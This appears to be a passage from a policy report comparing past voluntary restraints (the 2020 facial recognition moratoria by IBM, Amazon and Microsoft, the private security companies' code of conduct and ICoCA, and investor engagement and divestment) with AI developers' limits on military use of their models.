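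The treaty has still slowed these countries' efforts to rearm. Finland stopped making mines in 1981 and destroyed its stock of about a million after joining in 2012. e15's *Evropa se vrací ke zbraním, které zabíjejí i desítky let po válkách* quotes Colonel Riku Mikkonen of the army command, in Czech, as saying that Finland was starting "practically from zero". It could buy abroad, but many of its defense partners remain in the treaty and may not make or sell the mines. The companies' pledges of the 1990s never created a shortage like this, because they did not bind the suppliers that refused to sign.

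### What differs for AI

Motorola is the closest parallel to an AI developer, because it sold a general-purpose part that ended up in a weapon. Its promise not to knowingly sell for one particular use resembles a usage policy, and both are weak when the seller doesn't know how its product is used. Vishay, another electronics company, told Human Rights Watch that it often did not know the final customer or use of its parts, and Anthropic had a similar problem once Palantir had built Claude into Maven. But a mine maker could probably have bought a similar chip elsewhere, while a military may find the best AI model harder to replace.

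When Textron stopped producing cluster munitions, it cut jobs and closed or combined facilities, and restarting would have taken time and money. An AI developer that refuses to let the military use its model for targeting has no factory to close or sell, and it still trains the same model for everyone else. It can reverse its decision by changing a policy, as Google did in 2025, and outsiders can't check that it has kept its word by looking for an idle plant.

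A ban on military AI would also be harder to write. The cluster convention defines the weapon partly by the number and weight of its bomblets, which an inspector can count and weigh. A general-purpose AI model has no such physical features, and no government is likely to give up every use of these models to prevent one. A treaty would have to forbid a particular use, such as letting software select people to attack, and inspectors would need the military's records to tell whether it had complied.

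## The 2020 moratoria on selling facial recognition to police

Facial recognition is a closer parallel to general-purpose AI than landmines are, because a company can sell the software for one use and refuse to sell it for another. Within four days in June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each stopped or limited their sales of it, and there are now more than six years of results to examine.

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for other faces. Police mostly use it to identify people. An officer submits an image, perhaps from a shop's camera, and the software returns a list of similar faces from a database such as a collection of arrest photographs. The user sets how similar a face must be to appear on the list, and a lower setting produces more false matches.

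### What each company promised

| Company | What it stopped | Customers affected | Duration | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, June 8 | Offering "general purpose" facial recognition and analysis software | All | No end date | None |
| Amazon, June 10 | Police use of the facial recognition in Rekognition, its image-analysis service | Police | One year | None, though it hoped Congress would pass rules in that time |
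| Microsoft, June 11 | Sales of facial recognition | US police departments | Until the condition is met | A national law "grounded in human rights" |

IBM made the broadest promise. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company opposed any technology used for mass surveillance or racial profiling (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). The Verge reported that IBM would also stop developing and researching facial recognition (cited in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology*). But the promise covered only "general purpose" technology, which left room for systems built to order, and IBM would go on supporting existing clients (Axios, cited in ASIS International, *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*).

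Amazon's two-paragraph announcement exempted organizations that use Rekognition to find trafficking victims and missing children, naming Thorn, the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Marinus Analytics (Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*). Marinus supplies anti-trafficking tools to law enforcement (Biometric Update's *Amazon pauses sale of facial biometrics to police*), so some police work with Rekognition could continue through a partner.

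Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged that the company was not supplying facial recognition to any US police department at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). He was therefore promising not to start selling it. Only Amazon's promise had a time limit, though later accounts sometimes describe all three companies' promises as one-year pauses.

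### Why they acted in June 2020

By 2020, researchers had been documenting unequal error rates for two years. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The products were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*, all three companies had cut their errors. Amazon's product, which the first study had not covered, was wrong for about 31% of darker-skinned women.

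Amazon correctly objected that guessing gender is a different task from matching faces. But the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had also tested matching, and Rekognition had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with arrest photographs. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used too low a similarity setting for police work. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a much larger test of 189 algorithms, to which Amazon had not submitted its software. In one-to-one comparisons, many of the algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, though some of the most accurate showed little difference.

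This research had affected Microsoft before the protests. In April 2019 Smith said the company had turned down a California law enforcement agency that wanted the technology in officers' cars and body cameras. Microsoft had concluded that officers would disproportionately hold innocent women and minorities for questioning, because the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white men (Claims Journal (2019)).

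Campaigners had also been pressuring Amazon since May 2018, when the ACLU revealed the company's sales to police. Amazon at first defended the sales, arguing that nobody had reported abuse by police and that it was not the only provider (Biometric Update's *Amazon responds to call to stop marketing facial recognition to police*). Amazon workers joined the campaign. On May 27, 2020, two weeks before the pause, shareholders rejected several proposals about Rekognition and surveillance, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*.

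A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on May 25, and protests followed across the country. Krishna named Floyd in his letter. *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (Pisani, 2020) reports that Amazon gave no reason for the timing. The audits and the staff campaign had failed for two years to stop its police sales, but the pause came 16 days after the murder, so the protests best explain the date. The earlier research and campaigning probably explain why companies that wanted to respond chose facial recognition.

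### Where the policies stand in 2026

Amazon extended its pause in May 2021 without giving a reason or an end date (WHDH's *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition*). The pause remains in the company's service terms of May 2026, but their wording is narrower than the original announcement. Amazon bars police departments from using Rekognition's face comparison feature "in connection with criminal investigations" but lets them use it to look for missing persons. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* checked archived copies of the terms and found that they had included the limit to criminal investigations since June 26, 2020, about two weeks after the announcement.

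The current terms from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, also set rules for law enforcement agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence before anyone acts on a match that could affect someone's liberties. Sustained surveillance of one person needs an independent review, such as a court order, except in emergencies. Agencies must tell the public how they use the technology. These rules would have little purpose if the moratorium covered every agency, so Amazon evidently distinguishes police departments from other investigators.

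Amazon's moratorium seems to allow sales to federal agencies. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop found that the Justice Department had listed the FBI as a Rekognition customer. The entry described finding nudity, weapons and explosives in lawfully acquired images and did not mention faces. The FBI declined to tell Computer Weekly whether it could use face comparison, and Amazon said nothing in the entry showed that the moratorium had been violated. A former employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to UK police, which the company denies (Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*).

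Microsoft has made its rule stricter in some ways. In 2022 it began requiring new customers to apply for access to facial recognition, according to its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. Its code of conduct for business customers, updated in April 2025, bars the use of facial recognition "by or for" state and local police in the United States. It also bars law enforcement agencies worldwide from using real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, including body cameras, to identify people in public.

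The main ban again does not cover federal agencies. A week after Smith's promise, the ACLU said that Microsoft had earlier tried to sell the technology to the Drug Enforcement Administration and would not say whether it would sell to federal agencies in future (Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Facial Recognition Stance* (2020)). A June 2026 copy of Microsoft's guidance for its Face service allows approved public-sector customers to identify adult suspects who are already in custody, in countries with independent courts. It also allows identification in life-threatening emergencies.

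Microsoft's ban covers its own face software but not everything on its cloud. The Intercept (2020) reported in July that Microsoft hosted police surveillance vendors on its government cloud, including Veritone, which sells facial recognition to law enforcement. A partner that uses its own algorithm can sell to police without breaking the ban, and Microsoft earns money from the hosting.

IBM does not seem to have withdrawn its 2020 letter. In 2023, however, The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that it had signed a contract worth about £55 million with the UK Home Office for a biometrics platform that would include face matching for police and immigration officials. IBM said the system was not general-purpose and could not process video for mass surveillance. This fits the wording of the letter, though police would still be using facial recognition from IBM.

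### What happened to police use

Rekognition had few known police customers. The best documented was the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which stopped using it after Amazon's announcement. Orlando's police had already dropped their trial in 2019. Khalili pointed out in *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech* that nobody outside Amazon knew how many agencies used Rekognition.

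Police had also been using facial recognition before Amazon sold it. Researchers at Georgetown Law estimated in October 2016, a month before Rekognition's launch, that at least a quarter of state and local agencies could run searches through their own system or another agency's. Most police departments bought from lesser-known firms, according to The Independent. Two weeks after the moratoria, The New York Times reported that Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 after a false match. The search had used software from DataWorks Plus, a South Carolina company, with algorithms by NEC and Rank One Computing. None of the three companies had paused its sales.

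Clearview AI grew quickly in the same period. It had collected about three billion photos from social media and other websites, so police could search for people who had never been arrested. In January 2020 it told The New York Times that more than 600 agencies had started using its service in the previous year. In 2023 its chief executive told the BBC that US police had run nearly a million searches, a figure that nobody outside the company confirmed.

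The large companies' moratoria left little gap for Clearview to fill, because police were buying most of their facial recognition from other vendors. Clearview was already expanding before June 2020, and it sold access to a huge photo collection, which Amazon did not. No national count of searches exists, so nobody can say exactly how police use changed. Nothing public suggests that the moratoria reduced it, except at agencies such as Washington County's.

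Federal agencies also kept using commercial facial recognition services, sometimes with few safeguards. According to *Testimony of K.J. Bagchi Before the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights*, the Government Accountability Office found that the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice had used these services without requiring staff to take facial recognition training.

### City, state and federal law

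Some governments had acted before the companies did. San Francisco barred its agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, and from January 2020 a California law kept it off police body cameras for three years. Washington State adopted rules in the spring of 2020. The Next Web's *Microsoft's pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules* reported that the sponsor was a state senator who also worked for Microsoft, so the company's connection to legislation predated its pause.

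Local and state governments then adopted more limits. On June 24, 2020, Boston's council voted for a ban, and in September Portland, Oregon, adopted one that also covered private businesses. In 2021, Virginia required local police to get the legislature's permission before using the technology. King County, which includes Amazon's home city of Seattle, banned government use two weeks after Amazon extended its pause. The companies' announcements may have helped these measures pass, but Boston's council was already considering its ban when IBM wrote to Congress, and the protests were pushing both councils and companies to restrict the technology.

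Several limits did not last. California's body-camera law expired at the start of 2023. New Orleans adopted a ban in December 2020 but began letting its police use facial recognition for violent crimes in 2022, after a sharp rise in murders. Virginia, also in 2022, replaced its rule with one that permits listed uses of sufficiently accurate software. Even where a ban survived, officers could get around it. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighboring agencies to run searches for them.

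Congress never passed the federal law that Amazon and Microsoft asked for. In June 2020 House Democrats proposed a police reform bill that would have limited federal officers' use of facial recognition and banned its use with body cameras (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use*). The House passed it that month and again in March 2021, but the Senate never did. Talks on a compromise failed in September 2021, mainly over officers' protection from lawsuits, so the bill's failure is weak evidence of how persuasive the companies were. To settle Williams's lawsuit, Detroit's police accepted strict limits in 2024, including a rule against arresting anyone based only on a facial recognition match.

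### Whether the promises cost anything

Thorbecke (2020) reports in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition* that advocacy groups called Amazon's pause a "public relations stunt". They had some reason to, since Microsoft gave up no existing police sales, Amazon's police sales appear to have been small, and both companies left themselves free to sell to federal agencies.

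The charge that the companies acted for publicity fits the first announcements better than the years since. Amazon extended its pause in 2021, when the protests had subsided and it could have let the pause end. Both companies have stayed out of a market that might have grown. Even a promise made for publicity can bind a company, because withdrawing it would bring the criticism back. The ACLU treated the extension as a real gain while asking legislatures to do more (ACLU (2021)).

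There is less evidence that the companies influenced legislators. Their statements may have made it harder to dismiss the ACLU as hostile to police, since Microsoft itself had said that the technology would lead officers to stop innocent people. But there seems to be no public record of a city or state adopting a limit because a company had stopped selling. The companies also had an interest in how the law was written. Microsoft backed a California bill that the ACLU opposed because it would have regulated facial recognition instead of banning it. Legislators blocked the bill in June 2020.

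When Smith announced Microsoft's policy, he also raised the main objection to it. He said responsible companies would not necessarily serve the country or its Black citizens by leaving the market to companies unwilling to take a stand (Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police*). He concluded that Congress had to act. Under the bargaining model in "Exit, voice and bargaining power in theory", Microsoft's refusal did not leave police worse off, because they already had a rival supplier without such restrictions that suited them at least as well.

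Microsoft's condition therefore did little to help get a law passed. Police departments might have lobbied Congress for one if they had needed it to regain access to facial recognition, but they could keep buying from Clearview or NEC. An AI developer that refused military work until Congress passed safeguards would have the same problem if the Pentagon were already buying models from another company.

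The refusals may also have lasted partly because they cost little. Google dropped its pledge against weapons work once keeping it became costly, but Amazon and Microsoft have not yet faced a comparable temptation from local police. A large police contract that depended on one of their products would be a better test.

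## Codes of conduct for private security companies

Amazon and Microsoft each set their own limits on police use of facial recognition, and police could keep buying from companies that set none. Private security companies tried to avoid this problem by agreeing on one set of rules for their whole industry. They supply armed guards for embassies, convoys, mines and ships, often in places where local courts barely function. The United States has probably been their largest client. In 2012 the Department of Defense had 28,686 private security contractors in Afghanistan.

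### From Nisour Square to a shared code

On September 16, 2007, guards from Blackwater, an American company protecting US diplomats, killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. Krahmann (2016), in *Choice, voice, and exit*, counts at least 195 incidents in which Blackwater used force in Iraq from January 2005 to September 2007. Its guards fired first in 84% of them, although their contract allowed only defensive force. A 2000 US law let American courts try Pentagon contractors for crimes abroad, but it did not clearly cover contractors for the State Department, which had hired Blackwater. American courts eventually convicted four of the guards, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

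The killings made rules for the industry more urgent. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had already started talks among governments in early 2006, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Montreux Document*. On September 17, 2008, 17 states agreed on the Montreux Document, which is not legally binding and covers private military and security companies in armed conflict. Its first part restates the law that already binds states, and its second lists good practices, such as licensing and supervising the companies. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Participating States of the Montreux Document* listed 59 supporters in May 2024.

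The Montreux Document sets out what governments should do when they hire, host or license private security companies. In 2010 the companies adopted rules for themselves, the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers. The Code limits when guards may use force and requires companies to vet and train their staff and to handle grievances fairly. Paragraph 20 bars companies from contracts that would "directly and materially conflict" with the Code or with the law. This provision is the part of the Code most like an AI developer's usage policy, because it requires suppliers to turn down some work.

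Companies could sign the Code without anyone checking on them, and 708 had done so by June 2014. Krahmann explains that an industry usually regulates itself to win customers or to head off stricter laws. Stricter laws posed little threat, because the United States and Britain were against a proposed UN treaty on the industry and had no plans to license its work abroad. The Code's success therefore depended mainly on whether clients would prefer companies that followed it.

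### What the technical standards test

In 2011 Congress told the Pentagon to make its security contractors get third-party certification. The Pentagon had the security trade association ASIS write a standard with the American National Standards Institute. The standard, PSC.1, came out in 2012 and became the basis for an international standard, ISO 18788.

Both are management standards. PSC.1 requires a company to write down procedures for tasks such as screening its guards, follow them and revise them when they fail. Congress had also asked for minimum requirements for weapons training, but Krahmann found that the standard contains none for vetting, training or qualifications. A company that trains its guards for two days and one that trains them for two weeks could both comply if they followed their own procedures. A companion standard, PSC.2, lets companies assess themselves.

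### How the association works

In February 2013, companies, governments and civil society groups agreed on a charter for a body to enforce the Code, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2013). The body, the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), opened in Geneva that year. Its board has four seats for each of the three groups. ICoCA's *The Articles of Association* requires eight of the twelve votes for a decision, including at least two from each group, so any three industry directors can block action against a company.

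To be certified by ICoCA, a company must first show that an outside auditor has certified it to PSC.1, ISO 18788 or the maritime standard ISO 28007. ICoCA then checks whether the company's systems and policies also meet the Code. Certification lasts three years. Transitional members are still working toward certification, and affiliates have joined without it.

Companies assess themselves in writing every year. ICoCA's staff also follow news reports and information from member civil society groups, and the executive director can order a field review unless the board objects. If the board finds a breach, it sets a deadline for the company to correct it. The board must start suspension proceedings if the company does not take reasonable steps by then.

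Complainants must allege both a breach of the Code and harm to a person. ICoCA's staff normally first refer them to a grievance procedure, often the company's own, and will review that procedure if the complainant considers it unfair. The board can recommend a remedy or expel the company, but it cannot order compensation. Expulsion, the heaviest penalty, matters to a company only if clients care about membership.

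### Members, complaints and sanctions

ICoCA (2025) reported 177 member and affiliate companies at the end of October 2025. Membership has grown steadily in its last three annual reports.

| End of October | Certified | Transitional | Affiliates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 58 | 18 | 51 | 127 |
| 2024 | 67 | 17 | 73 | 157 |
| 2025 | 85 | 22 | 70 | 177 |

Even so, the 2025 total of 177 companies is a quarter of the number that had signed the Code by 2014, before companies had to pay dues and accept oversight. More than half of the 177 are not certified.

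ICoCA lists 57 complaints since it began work, 23 of them against member companies and 19 alleging a breach of the Code. It received 14 of them in 2025. That year it also had 13 active concerns about compliance and ended one company's membership or affiliation without giving the reason. The total of 57 differs slightly from the figures in ICoCA's *Registering a Complaint*, which lists 48 complaints from 2015 to 2024 and would bring the total to 62 with those from 2025.

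All of these counts are very low for companies that work in about 100 countries and territories. Member companies reported only five incidents in 2024, two of them involving force. They may behave better than Blackwater did, and few now work in a war as violent as Iraq's in 2007. But people living near a guarded mine may not know they can complain to an office in Geneva, and companies have little reason to report themselves. The low counts probably reflect underreporting more than good conduct.

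ICoCA also has few resources. In 2024 it had about ten staff, drew 39% of its income from the companies it oversees, and used more than half of its reserves to cover a deficit. The United States contributed about 108,000 Swiss francs that year, but ICoCA did not name it among its funders in 2025.

### Buyers who required the Code

The Code and the standards had force mainly because clients wrote them into contracts. From 2008, Congress required Pentagon contracts to include clauses on the selection, training and conduct of armed guards. The Pentagon's purchasing rules then required companies to meet PSC.1 for security work in combat and other military operations, and the British Foreign Office also required it.

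The State Department went further by requiring membership in ICoCA. Susan Benda, an American government lawyer who sat on the association's board, wrote for ICoCA that only members in good standing could bid to protect US missions in certain high-threat areas. The contracts also required them to follow the Code. This is the strongest published requirement, because a company that lost its membership could not bid.

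ICoCA (2020) included the United Nations in a list of clients that "required or preferred" membership, without specifying which clients required it. The list also included the United States, Britain, Switzerland, the shipping company Maersk and FIFA, soccer's governing body.

In a fundraising document, ICoCA (2022) said that more clients in Iraq made membership mandatory once enough companies there had joined. ICoCA had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a client can require membership and still have plenty of bidders once most of the larger companies in a market are members.

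Benda had left the board by late 2024. It is unclear whether the State Department still applies its rule. ICoCA's website still listed the United States as a member in November 2026.

Under the original articles, a government that joined promised to report on how it was carrying out the Montreux Document and to promote the Code in its own contracting. In 2023 the members voted to drop the reporting duty so that more states could join, and the new wording quoted by ICoCA (2023) also omits the promise about contracting. Uruguay, Belize and Panama have joined since.

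### What is known about conduct

Krahmann used Hirschman's terms to study whether the US government had raised standards as a client. She found that it relied on voice, through contract terms, and rarely on exit. Hundreds of companies had security contracts or subcontracts in Iraq, but ten received 75% of the money. Many government contracts required large numbers of guards at short notice, which only a few companies could supply.

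Those companies kept getting work after scandals. Blackwater changed its name to Xe and then Academi, agreed to pay tens of millions of dollars over violations of arms export rules, and won new Pentagon contracts in Afghanistan. Auditors found that another large contractor, Aegis, could not show that it had vetted its guards or that they were qualified to use their weapons, but the government did not bar it from further contracts. Officials told Congress that they sometimes kept contractors despite fraud, because the mission depended on them. The suppliers had leverage over their client, but it protected them from punishment.

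In a survey of officials who supervised security contracts in Iraq, almost 40% said their training had not prepared them for the job, and a quarter said they lacked time to do it well.

Reported shootings by contractors in Iraq fell in the two years after Nisour Square, as the United States set up a database of serious incidents and investigated more of them. This is one sign of better conduct, but the companies supplied the reports themselves, and violence in Iraq was falling anyway. The decline also came before the Code existed, so it is better evidence for close supervision by the client than for self-regulation.

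Krahmann's data end before the association had certified anyone, and there seems to be no study since then comparing the conduct of certified and uncertified companies. Certification alone cannot show whether certified companies behave better. For example, ICoCA (2025) certified that Triple Canopy's "systems and policies" meet the Code for work in Iraq and Kuwait, in a certificate valid until January 2028. Triple Canopy belongs to Constellis, the group that absorbed Blackwater's successor, and in the 2005–2007 figures Triple Canopy's guards fired first in 83% of 36 shooting incidents. The company may have changed a great deal since 2007, but the certificate does not measure how its guards behave.

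In December 2024, eleven years after it was founded, ICoCA carried out its first field-based review of a company's conduct. UN human rights experts had reported alleged abuses at Barrick's North Mara gold mine in Tanzania and mentioned the certified company that guards it. The reviewers interviewed guards, managers, police and residents, and found no credible evidence against the company. They did not investigate the public police who also work around the mine. They gave their detailed report to the company and to Barrick, which is an observer of the association, and published only a summary.

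### Companies that stayed outside

The Code was written for companies that guard people and property. It allows guards to shoot at people only to protect life, so a company hired to attack an enemy could not follow it. A government that wants a company to fight therefore has no reason to require the Code. The best-known company of that kind, Russia's Wagner Group, fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. President Putin said in 2023 that the Russian state had fully financed Wagner, and Russia does not support the Montreux Document.

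Codes of conduct for private security companies are limited because the companies most likely to join are those whose clients value a good reputation, while the worst abuses may come from companies whose clients do not.

Technology companies also mostly fall outside the Code, although ICoCA has begun to discuss surveillance tools, drones and AI. Students at the Geneva Graduate Institute, working with the association, recommended widening the Code's definition of a security provider to include technology companies that test weapons in conflict areas while giving military aid to one side. ICoCA is still considering a revision.

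### What a code for AI suppliers would need

One weakness in Anthropic's position in 2026 was that the Pentagon could turn to rivals without the same limits. A shared code could remove that weakness. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer all developers the terms in OpenAI's contract, which would have had a similar effect. An association with governments on its board would probably also raise fewer antitrust problems than a private agreement among competitors.

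The comparison is weaker on whom the rules restrain. The Code mostly restrains the supplier's employees, whereas Anthropic's two limits would have restrained the client. A client has good reason to want rules for guards, since a guard who shoots civilians endangers the client's mission. The Pentagon might well accept an AI code that covered testing, known failures and error reporting, because these would make the product more reliable. Such a code could be worth having, but it would not settle the dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance.

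Joining a code of conduct could put AI developers at a disadvantage with a client that resists limits. The State Department turned away bidders that had not joined ICoCA, but the Pentagon might turn away developers whose code forbids a lawful use, because Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language.

Other buyers could not easily replace the Pentagon in supporting a code of conduct for military AI. Mining and shipping companies hire the same kinds of guards as governments do, so their demand for certified guards supports the Code even when a government loses interest. A bank that buys an AI model has no similar stake in how the military uses it. Allied defense ministries have more reason to care, but they buy less.

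Congress could do more than an association of suppliers. It ordered the Pentagon to set conditions for private guards that the executive branch had not chosen to impose by itself. The Senate's 2026 draft on military AI would use the same power, and would apply to the armed forces' own conduct as well as to suppliers. An association of suppliers probably could not regulate the armed forces. ICoCA's reviewers at North Mara could examine the guards but had no authority over the police, so a similar body for AI would have no authority over the officers who use a model.

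## Engagement and divestment by investors

Shareholders may object to a military supplier's work even if the supplier has joined no code of conduct. They can press it to change through letters, meetings and votes (engagement) or sell their shares in protest (divestment). These correspond to Hirschman's voice and exit. Researchers have measured them much better than suppliers' attempts to influence defense ministries, because share prices are public and some investors record what they ask for.

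### One investor's requests to 613 companies

*Active ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) uses the records of one large, unnamed asset manager. Between 1999 and 2009, the manager pressed American companies on environmental and social issues and on corporate governance, such as executive pay. It logged a "milestone" when a company made an improvement it had sought, and the paper counts each milestone as a success.

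According to Karakaş's summary, also called *Active Ownership* (2015), the records cover 2,152 sequences of contacts with 613 companies, and 18% of the sequences succeeded. The success rate was 24% for governance requests and 13% for environmental and social ones, which also took more contacts. On average, success came almost a year and a half after the first contact.

Requests were more likely to succeed at companies that worried about their reputation, could afford the change and had room to improve. It also helped if the manager had persuaded the same company before. Cooperation mattered most for environmental and social requests. These succeeded 45.2% of the time when the manager worked with others and 2.8% of the time when it worked alone. Some of this gap may arise because investors have reason to join campaigns that are already going well.

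The researchers also compared the companies' share returns with those of similar-sized companies. In the year after the first contact, companies that agreed to a request outperformed their peers by 7.1 percentage points, and those that did not agree performed about the same as theirs. Dimson, Karakaş and Li's 2012 draft of *Active Ownership* had put the gain at 4.4 points for the same number of sequences, so the size of the effect seems to depend on how it is calculated. The result suggests that agreeing did not hurt shareholders, but it does not show that engagement caused the gain, because a company that is about to do well may find it easier to agree.

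It is also hard to tell how many of the changes would have happened anyway. In one of the draft's examples, the manager contacted a technology company three times and then recorded a milestone when the company adopted a recycling plan. Greenpeace had already publicly demanded that the company become greener. The manager may have helped, but its records don't show how much of the change was due to the manager rather than Greenpeace.

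### Investors acting together

*Coordinated Engagements* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2026) examines 31 joint campaigns organized by the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network founded with United Nations support. The campaigns began between 2007 and 2015 and involved 224 investment organizations and 960 companies in 63 countries. An average of 26 investors approached each company, and 52.7% of the 1,077 approaches with a recorded result succeeded.

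Some campaigns had lead investors who did most of the work, while others divided it equally. Having leaders raised the success rate by 23% to 31%, after the researchers controlled for differences between the companies and investors. Leaders did best when they came from the company's own country, especially where reliable information about companies was scarce. The PRI decided which campaigns had leaders, so investors could not simply choose the easy cases to lead. But almost all the campaigns with leaders came later, so the comparison is partly between two periods. The researchers think investors' growing experience is unlikely to explain the result.

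Many campaigns counted a success when a company's score on a checklist rose during the campaign, but a score can rise for reasons other than the campaign. For example, a campaign on companies' climate lobbying succeeded with every company it approached, which the researchers attribute to worldwide support for limiting warming to 2°C. Investors also have a commercial reason to claim success, because successful campaigns brought the participating investors money from new clients, particularly those with experience of leading campaigns.

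Hastreiter (2025), in *Can investor coalitions drive corporate climate action?*, ran a stricter test of Climate Action 100+, a coalition that presses large polluters to cut emissions. By 2023 it had more than 700 members, who together owned an average of 19.5% of each company it targeted. Hastreiter compared changes at these companies with those at other large emitters in the same industries.

Hastreiter found no evidence that the coalition had reduced emissions or improved climate disclosure. The companies set more ambitious targets for the medium and long term, but not for the short term. This effect came mainly from a group the coalition had added at its own discretion, which may have included companies already inclined to act. The coalition also had no more effect on companies in which its members owned a larger share. Hastreiter works for a research center that supplies data to the coalition,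 which, if anything, makes his negative findings more credible.

Climate Action 100+ (2026) disagrees, citing "emerging evidence" that companies under long-term pressure from many investors are advancing faster on emissions goals. Hastreiter discusses a study by Chuah and colleagues, which found that the targeted companies cut their emissions relative to their financial size, particularly in countries with more climate laws. He objects that this measure moves with commodity prices and leaves out emissions from customers' use of the products, which make up most of an oil company's total. His own measure uses physical output, which seems a better guide to what a company did. The companies, like the Pentagon with its AI principles, seem to have found it easier to adopt goals than to change their operations.

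### What selling shares does

When an investor sells shares on the stock market, another investor buys them and the company's cash does not change. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, point out that the sale can affect the company in only two ways. The new owners might press it harder than the old ones did, which is unlikely if the old ones sold because they cared more. Or the share price might fall far enough to raise the company's cost of capital, the return it must offer investors, making some of its projects unprofitable.

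Berk and van Binsbergen calculated how much divestment raises a company's cost of capital. Socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of American stock market wealth, they avoid about a quarter of companies, and the shares they avoid move very much like the shares they keep. Other investors therefore need only a tiny discount to buy what the first group sells. The cost of capital rises by 0.44 basis points (0.0044 of a percentage point), or $44,000 a year on $1 billion of capital. With a trade group's much higher estimate of socially conscious money, the increase is still only 8 basis points, or $800,000 a year (in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*). Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that such investors would need to hold more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

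They also checked what happened when companies entered or left the index that the largest social index fund follows. Share prices hardly moved, as their formula predicts. The result applies to large, easily traded companies. Divestment could hurt a small company that depends on a few lenders much more.

The boycott of South Africa under apartheid is the best-known historical test of divestment. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) looked for price changes when investors, legislators and companies turned against doing business there. They found little effect on South African markets or on foreign companies operating in the country, partly because South Africa accounted for a small part of those companies' business. The boycott may still have worked politically, since a campaign could isolate a government and embarrass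 its foreign partners without moving share prices.

If divestment did raise companies' financing costs, it might do harm. Hartzmark and Shue (2022), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, found that heavily polluting companies tended to pollute more when their financing costs rose, while already clean companies improved little when theirs fell. A company short of money has reason to keep its old plant running and postpone investment in a cleaner one. By analogy, a weapons maker short of money might cut testing before it gave up sales, but nobody seems to have studied this.

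### When voting beats selling

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, asked which method would work better in theory. In their model, a polluting company causes harm h to the world and could prevent it by paying a fixed cost d. Shareholders care somewhat about other people. Each gives a dollar gained by someone else a weight λ (lambda) between 0 and 1, where 0 means complete selfishness. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of the company votes for the cleanup if

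λ × [h − (1 − s) × d] > s × d

The right side is the shareholder's own loss. The left side is the net gain to everyone else, counting the other shareholders' losses, multiplied by λ. If s is tiny, the shareholder's own loss is close to zero, and anyone with λ even slightly above 0 will vote for the cleanup whenever h is greater than d. A majority of mildly unselfish, diversified shareholders therefore chooses the outcome that is best for society.

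The researchers illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could either release a toxic substance into the Ohio River or burn it. Burning it would have cost $19 million and prevented an estimated $350 million of harm. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so their share of the cost would have been $3.8 million. They would have favored burning the waste only if they valued a dollar of benefit to other people at more than about one cent of their own money. For an investor with $500,000 spread across the whole stock market, burning it would have cost 19 cents. The example is hypothetical, and the researchers have no evidence that the family took part in DuPont's decision.

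Selling requires more altruism than engagement, because each seller gives up a profitable investment and other investors partly undo the effect by buying. In the model, if 10% of investors refuse to hold shares in polluting companies, fewer than 10% of the companies clean up. With DuPont's figures, if every investor values a dollar to others at about four cents or less, nobody sells and no company changes. Selling can also push companies into cleanups that cost more than the harm they prevent.

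If most shareholders are completely selfish, they vote down every cleanup that costs them money. A few committed sellers may then achieve more than a vote can, though never the best result. The researchers also accept that selling is better at changing opinion. Each famous institution that sells makes news, whereas a shareholder vote makes news at most twice, when the company announces it and when it counts the votes.

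The case for voting also assumes that the vote is binding, that no single owner controls the company, and that everyone knows both the harm and the cost of preventing it. Finally, the model assumes that a company sells just as much after it cleans up, so a dirtier rival does not take its customers. This last assumption is often reasonable for a chemical plant, but it is the weakest one for military AI, because a company that adds a limit may lose the defense ministry's business to a supplier without one.

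### Shareholders of AI and defense-software companies

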